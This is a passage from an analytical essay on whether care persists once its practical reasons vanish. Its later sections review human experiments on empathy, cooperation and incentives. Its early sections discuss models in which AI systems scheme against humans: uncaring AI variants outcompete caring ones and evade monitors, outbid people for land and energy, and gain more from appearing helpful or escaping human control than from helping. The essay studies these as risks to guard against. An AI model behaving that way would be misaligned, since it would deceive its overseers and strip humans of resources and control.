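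This claim assumes that the AI population's goals are insatiable, meaning that the more capable it becomes, the more an extra unit of resources is worth to it relative to what humans would lose. Few people are like that. A rich woman soon runs out of things she would rather do with her money than support her elderly father, so she needs only moderate concern for him to keep paying. Mohseni accepts that if an AI population's goals could be satisfied, the alignment required of it would stay well below 1. Mohseni ran a computer search over many settings of the model, including cases where the AI population had high independence and bargaining power and humans had a lot to lose from conflict. In those cases, some care was nearly always necessary, but the median alignment required was 0.98 when goals were insatiable and 0.51 when they were not.

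### Four objections

The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better than they are at everything. The supply of AI is limited, so it makes sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Mohseni replies that this argument shows only that humans add something. If they add 10% to output but need 25% of the resources, they have useful work to do but are still worse off than before. Smith himself makes an exception for cases where it is profitable to take energy from people and use it to run more AI.

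Other people expect AI to make the world so rich that keeping humans comfortable would cost almost nothing. Mohseni replies that a low cost is no reason to pay it, if one doesn't care about the people who benefit. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, though the country could afford to feed them. (Many of the horses there today belong to people who are fond of horses.)

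The objection that humans would need a shrinking share of resources is more effective against the claim that alignment must be nearly perfect. Suppose that each time AI became ten times as capable, humans could also do ten times as much with each unit of resources. When capability rose from 10 to 100, the share humans needed would fall from a quarter to a fortieth, and the minimum alignment would stay at 0.80. Mohseni concedes this but doubts that the human share can keep shrinking, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

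An AI population that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would then be no worse off than before. The sick man's neighbour stops visiting after the will changes, but does him no other harm. But the stronger side will leave the weaker side alone only if it doesn't want what the weaker side has. An AI population could ruin people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

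Finally, the law might protect people whom nobody needs. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could live on income from what they own, provided that everyone accepts the same law. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they have reason to keep trading with humans. Mohseni answers that self-interest will lead AI systems to respect such arrangements only while they gain enough from trade or would lose enough by breaking the law. After that, the law would protect humans only if another AI system cared about them and enforced it, or if the AI had a built-in constraint, which would be a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, other people's protection depends on whether those who control it care about them.

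This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that law makes care unnecessary. But enforcing a law may require much less care than obeying it does. A judge who stops a greedy uncle from taking a disabled child's inheritance gives up nothing she wanted for herself. The child benefits only because the judge is not competing for the money, as an AI enforcer with insatiable goals might be.

### How competition can remove care

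The weaker side must then rely on care, which Mohseni argues may not survive either. Developers copy, modify and retire many AI variants. Suppose that variants that keep more resources spread faster. A caring variant that leaves humans a quarter of its resources will then become less common relative to one that leaves them nothing, unless the uncaring variant faces an expected penalty at least as large as that quarter.

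If monitors catch 40% of uncaring variants and take half of what they have, the expected penalty is 20%, and the uncaring variants take over. If the monitors catch 80%, the expected penalty rises to 40%, and care survives. But if the monitors come from the AI population, they become less effective as uncaring variants spread among them. In this example, care then survives only while uncaring variants make up less than 37.5% of the population.

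People don't multiply in proportion to what they keep, so this is no reason to expect kindness to die out among neighbours. It fits businesses better. A care home that spends heavily on comforts its residents' families never see may lose out to one that doesn't, unless inspectors or customers notice the difference. Mohseni calls such penalties sanctions, a term broad enough to include customers leaving and developers retiring a system.

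Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find one way AI systems could keep helping humans despite competition. AI systems of the same family share software and equipment, so a single failure can disable all of them at once. If humans mostly repair the systems that have helped them, helping works as insurance. Similarly, a village shopkeeper might give his customers credit because he would need their help to rebuild after a fire.

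Suppose such a failure occurs in 2% of generations of AI systems, and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. If humans always repair helpful systems and never unhelpful ones, and no system can recover without them, competition favours a family that devotes a fifth of its activity to helping. This share falls to zero once the family's own capacity for repair reaches about a fifth of what humans can provide. Even if the family has no such capacity, competition favours helping only if humans repair helpful systems more than about 86% of the time and unhelpful ones less than about 14%.

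Humans may not keep checking which systems have been helpful. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who leave it to others do better than those who do it. Lo and Zhao show that checking then dies out, and helping dies out after it.

Even if AI systems continue to give humans some help, humans may still die out. In one set of simulations, humans were certain to keep growing in number only if at least 32% of AI activity helped them. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that began in the same state and differed only in when the failures happened. Humans reached the safe level within ten generations in 52% of them. However, AI systems that could not recover on their own could not wipe humans out, because the systems harming humans declined as humans did.

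Lo and Zhao count any helpful behaviour as "alignment", whatever produces it, so the shopkeeper's credit would qualify. Mohseni uses the word for the weight that AI gives to human good, and in those terms the credit is exchange. Lo and Zhao have therefore found a form of exchange that can survive competition, but it too ends when the stronger side can manage alone. They also complicate Mohseni's remedy, because when humans judge AI systems imperfectly, very severe penalties can give a system more to gain from appearing helpful, or from escaping human control, than from being helpful.

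### Caring for someone and cooperating with them

It matters whether the stronger side would care about the weaker side's welfare or cooperate with it. Caring about someone's welfare means wanting their life to go well, while cooperating with them means respecting their aims as they see them, by being honest, dealing fairly and keeping agreements. Cooperation suits people of roughly equal power, who can retaliate if cheated, but concern for welfare can extend to babies and animals, who can't make agreements. Hume's "gentle usage" is concern for welfare, and his justice is close to cooperation.

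Fair dealing and concern for someone's welfare can each exist without the other. Business partners may deal fairly with each other for years without caring how the other's life goes. A devoted son may keep his mother warm and well fed but sell her house without asking her. If she can no longer object, his concern for her welfare won't necessarily stop him, since he may be sure he knows what is good for her.

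Mohseni's model mostly leaves this out, because it measures how well humans do by the resources they get. People could have more than they had before AI and still have no say in anything, like well-kept pets. Mohseni treats domestication as an outcome to avoid, and extends the model to humans who also value being able to correct the AI. In that version, the AI must be aligned to a certain degree before it will accept correction, even if its goals are not insatiable. The more likely humans are to correct it, the more aligned it must be. Similarly, the son might happily promise to consult his mother if he expected her to agree, but he would have to care more about her having a say if he thought she would refuse to sell.

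## Laboratory experiments that remove the reason for helping

We can't tell how much a son cares about his mother having a say unless she refuses to sell her house, which may never happen. In an experiment, psychologists and economists can create the test themselves. They give people a reason to help, take it away from a randomly chosen half, and count how many in each half help. Because the choice is random, a large difference between the halves is probably due to losing the reason.

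### Letting people walk away

Watching someone suffer is unpleasant, so a person who helps may only want to end her own discomfort. The American psychologist Daniel Batson reasoned that such a person would be just as content to leave. Leaving would not satisfy someone who wants the sufferer's pain to end, because the pain would continue after she left.

In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women studying psychology each watched what they thought was live video of a young woman called Elaine getting electric shocks while she did a memory task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was acting. After two trials she showed clear signs of suffering, and explained that a horse had once thrown her against an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

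Half of the participants knew that they could leave after the second trial if they said no, while the others would have to keep watching. Each had also read a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look either much like her own or quite different. Batson expected participants to feel more concern for an Elaine who resembled them. The proportions who agreed to take the shocks were:

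| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Most women helped only if they would otherwise have had to watch when Elaine seemed different from them, but being free to leave made no clear difference when she seemed similar. Each figure represents only 11 women, so one woman's choice would move it by nine percentage points, but the difference between 2 helpers out of 11 and 10 out of 11 is too large to attribute to chance.

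A second experiment, with 48 women, changed what participants thought they were feeling. Batson's team gave them a placebo and said it would cause either warmth and sensitivity or uneasiness. A woman who attributed her uneasiness to the pill would interpret her other feelings as concern for Elaine, while one who attributed her warmth to the pill would interpret them as distress. Among the women who were free to leave, 83% of those led to interpret their feelings as concern helped, compared with 33% of those led to interpret them as distress. Among those who had to keep watching, the figures were 58% and 75%.

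A woman who leaves the room still knows that Elaine is in pain, so she may help to avoid remembering it. In 2009 Stocks, Lishner and Decker told some participants that a procedure would soon delete their memory of a person in need. Those who felt empathy for that person helped about as much as empathic participants who expected to remember. People may also help because they fear disapproval. Fultz and colleagues tested this in 1986 by letting people decide in secret whether to spend time with a lonely student, and those who felt more empathy still offered more time.

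Batson and colleagues also tested whether people wanted the other person to be helped or wanted to be the helper. In a 1988 study, some participants learned that the person they had expected to help no longer needed help. Those who had felt a lot of empathy were as pleased by this as when they had helped the person themselves. A neighbour who cared about the old man would be just as pleased if the niece took over.

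### Sadness and oneness

Robert Cialdini thought Batson had overlooked a selfish motive. Feeling for Elaine makes people sad, and they may help her because it cheers them up in a way that walking out may not. In 1987 Cialdini and colleagues gave some participants unexpected money or praise before asking them to help. Among participants who felt for Elaine, those who got money or praise helped less than those who got nothing. In another experiment, participants took a fake drug that they believed would keep their mood from changing for a while, so they would not expect helping to cheer them up. Again, empathy led to little extra help.

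Batson suspected that the money and praise had distracted people from Elaine. In 1989 he and his colleagues told some participants that, whether or not they helped, they would soon watch a film that would put them in a good mood. High-empathy participants helped just as much when they expected the film. But Schaller and Cialdini had reported the opposite a year earlier, after promising people a comedy tape, so the results did not consistently support either side.

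Cialdini's second explanation is that people help those in whom they see something of themselves. In 1997 he and his colleagues asked students to imagine that a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had been evicted. The students said how much help they would give and how much concern they felt. They also chose between pairs of circles to show how far they and the other person overlapped. Once the researchers took this sense of "oneness" into account, concern no longer predicted help, and they concluded that such help is not selfless.

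Batson and colleagues objected that imagining an eviction is not the same as helping someone. In their experiments, people who felt more concern for a student in difficulty helped her more, whether she attended their university or a rival one. A sense of merging with her did not explain this.

Even if oneness leads people to help, it isn't clear that this makes the help selfish. A participant who takes Elaine's shocks has not confused herself with Elaine, since she knows which of them is about to be hurt. Oneness may explain why she wants Elaine to be safe without being her goal, just as a belief about someone's character can explain love without being its aim.

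Batson's experiments are good evidence that some people help for more than their own relief, but they also show how fragile that help could be. Among women who were free to leave, changing a few of Elaine's questionnaire answers to make her seem less similar to them cut the helping rate from 91% to 18%. So the women who helped the similar Elaine may have had final care for her, but most of them would probably have left her if they had read the other questionnaire. Defenders of the constitutive claim say this combination is impossible. Similar questionnaire answers are also a poor reason for caring about anyone's pain, as most of those women would surely have agreed.

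The severity of the shocks also made a difference. In a 1983 study, Batson and colleagues described the shocks as clearly painful, though not harmful. Even participants who felt mostly empathy now tended to leave when they could. Batson took this to mean that worry about themselves had overridden their concern for the other person.

### When both players know which round is last

People also help others because they may be repaid. Economists can remove this reason by telling two players which round of a prisoner's dilemma will be their last. Self-interested players who were certain of each other's reasoning would then never cooperate.

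Real players do cooperate, even when they know which round will be the last. In an experiment that Selten and Stoecker published in 1986, 35 people each played 25 matches of ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner for each match. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a match. A known ending still reduces cooperation. In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó found that people cooperated less in matches of fixed length than in matches of the same average length that could end at random after any round.

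Economists long disagreed about whether people cooperate less as they gain experience with games that have a known last round. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with matches of four or eight rounds. They found that people learn to cooperate up to a certain round, as long as their partner does, and tend to stop earlier with each new match. How much people cooperate at first depends on the payoffs, which explains why earlier studies seemed to conflict. But under every set of payoffs they examined, cooperation broke down in the last rounds first and then in earlier ones.

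This looks like strong support for the stability claim. The reward for cooperating disappears in the last round, and people who have noticed this stop cooperating then, and stop a round sooner the next time they play. But a player who defects in round seven may have been quite willing to keep cooperating with someone who would do the same. She may defect because she has learned that most partners defect in round eight and she doesn't want to be the one who gets nothing. The round in which she starts defecting would then depend on what she expects of other people as well as what she wants for them.

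### Generosity before anyone could profit from it

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by keeping the future reward secret. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, asked 215 Oxford students to divide £8 with a stranger. They could be mean, keeping £7 and giving £1, or generous, keeping £4.50 and giving £3.50. Some knew from the start that they would play a second game in which they could reveal their choice to somebody else. The others learned about the second game only after they had divided the money.

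In the second game, a truster decided whether to send money to a trustee. If he kept it, he got £3 and the trustee £2. If he sent it, the trustee could return a fair share, leaving herself £6 and him £5, or keep most of the money, leaving herself £10 and him £1. They played only once, so she had no reputation to protect.

Overall, 23% of students made the generous choice in the first game. Of these, 80% later returned a fair share, compared with 28% of those who had chosen ungenerously. Unprompted generosity was therefore quite a good predictor of whether a student would be honest when honesty cost £4.

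The students who knew about the second game had a reason to fake generosity. Among them, 11% were generous and then pocketed the money, compared with 3% of those who hadn't known. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but only ten students in the whole experiment did this. Generosity predicted honesty somewhat less well among students who knew about the second game, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

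These results don't show that few people scheme, because scheming earned little. Being generous cost £2.50. If a truster then sent the money, a trustee who pocketed it got £10 instead of £2, so faking was worthwhile only if it raised her chance of being trusted by more than 2.50/8, or 31 percentage points. Across the conditions in which trustees could communicate, 65% of trusters sent money to someone who reported being generous and 29% to someone who reported being mean or said nothing. At those rates, faking gained a schemer 0.36 × £8 − £2.50, or about 38p, on average.

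Lying, which cost nothing, was much more common. In one version of the experiment, the trustees could claim whatever they liked about their earlier choice. Of the students who had been mean, 60% said they had been generous, and 78% of those liars then kept the money. By contrast, 15 of the 18 students who told the truth returned a fair share, including some who had admitted to being mean.

Trusters seemed to allow for this, especially those who kept the money when they were trustees themselves. Of these people, 63% trusted a trustee when they learned that she had been generous without knowing about the second game, compared with 40% when she might have been planning ahead, though with so few people the difference is only suggestive. Like Cicero, they seemed to care why she had been generous, and they had a practical reason to, since they were deciding whether to trust her.

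### Choosing not to know who gets hurt

The students who divided £8 knew how each choice would affect the stranger, but Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let people avoid finding out. In their basic game, a player chose either $6 for himself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. About three quarters chose the equal split, giving up $1 so that the stranger could have $4 more.

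In a second version, the player still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but he didn't know which was better for the stranger. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5. He could find out for free by clicking a button. Someone who had chosen the equal split because he cared what the stranger got should have clicked.

About 44% of players did not click. When the $6 option did hurt the stranger, only 6 of 16 players chose the fairer one. Fairness cost no more than before, and the only change was that players were no longer certain they were being unfair. For many of them, that certainty seems to have been the reason for sharing.

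Later experiments have confirmed the pattern with many more people. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided information about how their choices would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

Vu and colleagues think that many people avoid the information to keep a good opinion of themselves, though some may just be inattentive. Not knowing helps someone who shares only to avoid feeling selfish, but it doesn't help the visitor who cares whether the sick man is in pain, because the man would be in just as much pain if the visitor didn't ask.

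Most of those who didn't click would presumably have given up a dollar to share if the screen had shown them the stranger's payoff, so these results don't mean that 40% of people are indifferent to others. The people who would have shared had real concern for the stranger, but it was too weak to make them check the payoff.

### Choosing not to know what help will cost

Avoiding an easily learned fact can also count in a person's favour. When Ruth agrees to drive to the hospital without asking how far it is, she doesn't know how much she will lose, and she gives up an excuse for staying at home. A player who doesn't click in Dana's game avoids learning what he will do to somebody else, and so keeps his excuse. Hoffman and colleagues predicted in their envelope game that people would trust partners who don't check how much they would lose by helping.

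Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested that prediction in two experiments. In the first, participants could find out what cooperating would cost them before deciding. In the second, the researchers showed everyone the cost and timed how long each person thought about it. Participants calculated less when others could see how they decided. Observers placed more trust in people who cooperated without calculating than in those who calculated first, and the uncalculating cooperators did prove more trustworthy.

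These results fitted the theory almost perfectly, but an attempt to replicate Jordan's work failed, according to FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The attempt was part of a larger project by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 social scientists bet on which of 41 online experiments would hold up when repeated, then repeated the 12 that the market rated highest, the 12 it rated lowest and two picked at random.

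Holzmeister and colleagues report that only 54% of the studies replicated, and that the effects in the repeats were on average 45% as large as the original ones. A failed repeat may mean that there was never an effect, or that the effect is real but smaller than the first study suggested. Projects of this kind also usually test one central result from each paper, so a failure need not refute the paper's other results.

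The largest test so far gave mixed results. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, recruited 13,073 people in Britain for five experiments and published their predictions in advance. In the first experiment, a potential helper learned that one player had trusted another with 10p and got nothing back. She could give the victim 15p at a cost to herself of between 0p and 10p, and she could first check the exact cost, which was always 5p. An observer then decided how much of his own 10p to send her. The experimenters tripled this amount, and she chose what share to return.

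78% of potential helpers checked when nobody could see whether they had, compared with 69% when observers could see. This supports Jordan's claim that people check less when somebody is watching, although most still checked.

The evidence that observers value helping without checking was weaker. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had, a gap that chance could easily explain. Of the two statistical methods Engeler and Raihani chose beforehand, one gave modest support for a real difference and the other gave none. Among observers who answered nearly all the questions about the rules correctly, the gap was wider, at 68.3% against 62.7%. People who don't fully understand the instructions may miss the reasoning behind the envelope game.

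Helpers who didn't check were in fact more trustworthy. They returned 48.7% of what they received, while those who checked returned 43.5%, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. In money the difference was small, at most about a penny and a half, because a helper could receive no more than 30p. Helpers who checked weren't untrustworthy, since they too returned more than the observer could have made them return.

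But when people paid to punish the cheat instead of helping his victim, observers trusted those who hadn't checked the cost no more than those who had. Punishing someone without checking the cost might show a commitment to fairness, or a liking for hurting people.

In another of the experiments, potential helpers knew that helping would cost them 5p, but not how much the recipient would gain, which could be anything from 1p to 30p. Engeler and Raihani expected observers to prefer people who didn't check the benefit, too, but observers sent nearly the same amount to those who checked and those who didn't. Someone who helps without asking how much good it will do is clearly different from Dana's players, who avoided learning whether they were doing harm. But it is hard to say whether she is more caring than someone who asks. A friend who brings soup to a sick man without finding out whether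 he can swallow it is generous but not very attentive to what he needs.

### Ten seconds to decide

Some researchers have suggested that people are kinder when they don't have time to think, which would mean that reflection can weaken concern for others. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in 2012 that people whose daily lives reward cooperation get into the habit of cooperating, and do so even in a one-off game unless they stop to work out that it isn't in their interest. In one of their studies, people who decided within ten seconds gave more to a common fund than people who had to wait.

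Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 repetitions of that study from laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Each participant had $4, or a similar sum in local money, and played with three others. The experimenters doubled whatever the four contributed and divided the total equally among them, so a person who put in a dollar got only 50 cents of it back. Half the participants had to decide in under ten seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long before deciding.

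Participants under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is essentially no difference. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues counted only the people who had obeyed the time limit, as Rand's team had done, those under pressure gave 10.37 percentage points more.

The second comparison is misleading, because 66% of the people under time pressure were too slow and only 7.5% of the others were too quick. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all people are sharers, who give 80% of their money, and half are keepers, who give 40%, and that time pressure doesn't change what anyone gives. The average gift is then 60%. If 25 of 50 sharers but only 9 of 50 keepers answer in time, those 34 people give 69% on average. That is nine points more than the people who waited, even though time pressure made nobody more generous.

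Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that time pressure increased cooperation in an experiment designed to make more people obey the time limit, and that none of the 12 earlier studies by groups independent of Rand's had found this. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* found no significant effect, even after excluding people who had misunderstood the game.

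On this evidence, telling people to hurry or to think has little effect on how generous they are. This mildly supports the view that care can survive reflection. It doesn't count much against the idea that uncalculating help is a good sign, because some people may be disposed to help without considering what they would give up, and time pressure can't give others that disposition.

### Raising the cost until the help stops

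An experimenter can also make helping harder, instead of removing a reason for it, and see when it stops. Psychologists have long measured animals' motivation this way. A rat may have to press a lever twice for its first piece of food, then four times for the next, then eight, and the point where it gives up indicates how much it wants the food.

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, proposes using this method to compare the motives of people and AI systems. In its example, a man volunteers for a charity to impress a woman. The organisers could send her to another site or lengthen his shifts, and see whether he still comes. But he might keep coming because he is stubborn about everything. The paper therefore sets two conditions for saying that one agent acts more morally than another. The first agent must be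 slower to give up the morally relevant behaviour as the burden grows, and it must still respond sensibly to burdens when nothing moral is at stake.

The first part of the test was tried on artificial agents in a simple computer world. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short one could digest only yellow fruit, couldn't reach the trees and often failed to pick from the shrubs. The tall agent could help the short one by picking yellow fruit and dropping it. A strip of desert separated the yellow fruit from the red, and the wider the desert, the more eating time the tall agent lost by crossing it to help.

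The designers gave the tall agent a reward that depended partly on the short one. Leaving out some smoothing over time, it was

own fruit − *β* × (how far its own takings exceeded its partner's)

with nothing subtracted when it wasn't ahead. They trained three versions, with *β* at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so being four fruits ahead would cost them 3, 2 and 1 respectively. They then tested each version with deserts of up to 20 squares, when the widest in training had been 15. The version with the highest *β* kept helping most as the desert grew. The one with the lowest stopped as soon as helping became costly.

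This is a useful check on the method, because the designers knew how strong each agent's motive was before they measured it, which nobody can know about a volunteer. But Mao and colleagues did not test the second condition, so they say they can't conclude anything about the agents' morality. They doubt that the agents would behave differently if the short one were removed. The reward is also an odd stand-in for care, because it penalises an agent for being better off than its partner, whether or not the partner does well, and the agent can narrow the gap by eating less.

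This early method was tried on small networks trained for a single game, not on the language models most people now mean by AI. The researchers included a version of the fruit world in Melting Pot 2.0, a public collection of test environments, so others can run the missing half of the test.

Even if an agent met both conditions, making it harder to help would show only how strong the motive is, which Railton distinguished from its structure. The neighbour who wants a house might visit through snow and illness, long after a fond but busy friend had given up, while remaining sensible about the price of petrol. Conversely, some of Batson's participants may have cared about Elaine for her own sake but not enough to accept painful shocks. The organisers would learn more about what the volunteer wants by sending the woman to another site than by lengthening his shifts.

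### Pennies and minutes

In most of these experiments, helping cost very little. About 84% of potential helpers in Engeler and Raihani's first experiment paid to help the victim, but it cost them only 5p. Someone who gives up 5p for a stranger may or may not post the sick man's £500 to his niece. The envelope game is about the rare day when the temptation is large, and no university can tempt thousands of people that strongly. Gambetta and Przepiorka suspect that people would scheme much harder if more were at stake.

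The sessions were also short. Engeler and Raihani's typically took six or seven minutes, and Gambetta and Przepiorka's about 75. A participant who still helps after losing one reason to do so shows that her help didn't depend on that reason that day. Over the following months or years, she might still stop because she grew tired, met someone needier or changed her mind about what she owes people. Behaviour can change even within an hour. Someone who watched only the first few matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma would see people cooperate almost to the end, and would miss that they stop cooperating earlier as they gain experience.

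The experiments were short, which may also make people look less caring than they are. The participants were mostly strangers who would never knowingly meet again, so they had no shared past, no promises to keep and no time to grow fond of each other. Someone who starts helping for a practical reason may continue because he comes to like the person he helps, but the experiments ended too soon for that to happen.

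Experiments that use a placebo and a recording of a stranger could run longer and involve larger sums, which would help. But researchers can't make a woman's husband ill to see whether she is still looking after him three years later.

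## Evidence from payments, illness and wartime rescue

Researchers can find out whether wives stayed with husbands who fell ill, count how often people are considerate when an institution starts or stops paying them for it, and ask people why they risked their lives to hide a stranger. This evidence is messier than Batson's experiments, but some of it involves higher stakes and some covers much longer periods.

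### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. If parents were late, a teacher had to wait with their child, and the contract mentioned no penalty. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late collections. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

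The average number of late collections per centre each week was:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled when parents had to pay for it and stayed high when they no longer had to. This became the best-known example of crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens people's other motives for doing something.

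Gneezy and Rustichini offer one explanation along those lines. Before the fine, parents may have thought the teacher who waited was being generous and that they shouldn't take advantage. Once they were paying for lateness, they felt entitled to be as late as they liked. But ending the fine should have made the teacher's waiting a favour again. To explain why parents didn't go back to their old habits, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

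Their other explanation depends on what parents learned about the manager, not on goodwill. At first, parents didn't know what she would do if they were often late, and she might have expelled their child. When she introduced a small fine instead, they concluded that she had nothing worse in mind, and they had no reason to change their minds when the fine ended. This would also explain why lateness rose gradually over several weeks, as parents tested how much lateness she would tolerate. Gneezy and Rustichini say they can't rule out either explanation.

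The fine damaged something like care if parents had been punctual for the teacher's sake, but not if they had been punctual because they feared the manager. The researchers recorded when parents arrived, and both explanations predict the same arrival times, so we can't tell from these records which is right.

The fines went to the owner, and the teachers got nothing extra for staying late. So a parent who had always come on time because the teacher wanted to go home still had the same reason to do so after the fine was introduced. Parents may not have known where the money went, since the notice told them only to add the fine to their monthly payment. But any parent who did know and started coming late probably hadn't been thinking much about the teacher.

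Each of the six centres had about 34 children, and so about 170 collections a week. Late collections rose from about 5% of these to about 11%, so the small fine didn't destroy whatever made parents punctual the rest of the time.

### A fine that worked

In January 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

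The figure for 2012 is an estimate, because only 11 centres had kept complete records. In those 11, late collections between January and May fell from 271 to 157, although they rose in three centres. There was also no comparison group of centres without a fine, so something else may have helped to reduce lateness that year.

Even so, the design of the French fines may help explain why the result was so different from the one in Haifa. The fines rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, from €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour. Two parents on the minimum wage with two children would pay €12 for being an hour late, which was more than either earned in an hour. The town could also exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, but it didn't say exactly when it would, so parents couldn't be sure what would happen if they kept being late.

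The town also appealed to parents' consideration for the staff. It spent a year planning the scheme with a working group that included parents, and it explained the fine by saying that staff had families to get home to. The mayor complained about a parent who had gone to the supermarket before turning up an hour late and hadn't apologised.

Deschamps and Pénin think that the tougher penalties and the appeal to consideration both helped, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. If the penalties mattered more, parents came on time to save money or to keep their child's place, but if the appeal did, the fine may have reminded some of them that they ought to care about the staff.

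### Rewards for giving blood

The worry that payment reduces goodwill predates the Haifa study. In 1970, the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that blood donation should remain a gift, and that paying for blood would be both inefficient and morally damaging. Many national blood services still follow guidelines against paying donors.

A 2013 review by the economist Mario Macis and two colleagues covered studies of real donors in Switzerland, Italy, Argentina and the United States. The studies tested 19 different rewards, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, and 18 of them increased donations. The exception was a free cholesterol test, although people in earlier surveys had said that free health checks were among the rewards they would like most. Macis thinks surveys like these, about imaginary rewards, are one reason researchers had expected rewards to backfire.

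Other evidence is less favourable to rewards. *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, a review that pooled several studies, found that incentives didn't increase how much blood people gave. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that only the more valuable rewards increased donations. Macis's count of how many rewards had a positive effect also shows little about how large the effects were. The two reviews disagree about whether rewards help, but neither found that they generally reduce donations.

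The studies most relevant to the stability claim kept counting donations after the reward had ended. Goette and Stutzer (2020), in *Blood donations and incentives*, offered a lottery ticket to some of more than 10,000 previous donors during a three-month experiment, and followed them for another 15 months. The tickets increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, and donations did not fall afterwards. The 2013 review quoted in Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* also found no later effects on donations, though it accepts that temporary rewards might still affect people's motives in the long run.

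These studies measure conduct, so they don't show whether a particular donor came for the patients, the lottery ticket or the refreshments. But most of the donors in Goette and Stutzer's study had presumably given blood before without a ticket, so they already had another reason to give. If the ticket had replaced that reason, donations should have dropped once the tickets stopped. Similarly, someone who starts getting paid to visit a sick friend need not stop being fond of him, even if the money leads to more frequent visits.

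### Payments for getting vaccinated

A Swedish study, *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021), looked at what people thought as well as what they did. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group 200 kronor, about $24, to have their first dose of a vaccine. The payment raised the share who did so by about four percentage points.

Critics of such payments had warned that people would expect money for further doses, lose their sense of duty or suspect that the vaccine was unsafe. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) tested these predictions in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. They compared 1,131 people who had received the offer with 3,888 who hadn't, using Sweden's vaccination records and two later surveys.

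People who had been offered money for a first vaccine dose were no less likely to have a second than people who had not, even though nobody in the study was offered money for the second. The margin of error allows for a fall of at most half a percentage point. The two groups were also about equally likely to have a third dose, and to say that they had a moral duty to get vaccinated for the good of society. They gave similar amounts when the researchers let them donate to charities that promote vaccination. Trust in the authorities and companies that provided the vaccines was no lower among those who had been offered money.

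Schneider and colleagues also studied 3,062 people in 12 American states that had offered money or prizes for vaccination. Most people didn't know about these schemes, so the researchers told a randomly chosen half about them. About five days later, this half were no less willing than the others to have another dose or give blood, and felt no less of a duty to get vaccinated. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues found in *Incentives to Vaccinate* (2024) that $20 raised uptake by 13 percentage points at first and by 9 in the long run, and did not reduce later vaccination.

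This research offers evidence about motive as well as conduct, though the evidence about motive is weaker. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, so people may return for a second dose without thinking about anyone else. Their statements about their duty to society are more direct evidence of motive, but people can make them without giving anything up. The donations are better evidence because people gave up money for the sake of others.

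The finding about trust may also not apply to every vaccine. *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust* points out that people had already made up their minds about the COVID-19 vaccines when the payments began. People offered money to take a newly approved vaccine might still see the offer as a warning.

### Why a fine might do more damage than a reward

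Part of the explanation may be that a fine for lateness can feel like permission. Parents who have paid it can tell themselves that they owe the teacher nothing more. A gift card for giving blood doesn't give anyone an excuse to stay home. If that is right, blood donors who could pay a few dollars to miss an appointment without guilt might behave like the parents in Haifa. Rewards for donors also tend to look like thanks, as Macis observes, while a fine can suggest that the manager thinks parents are selfish.

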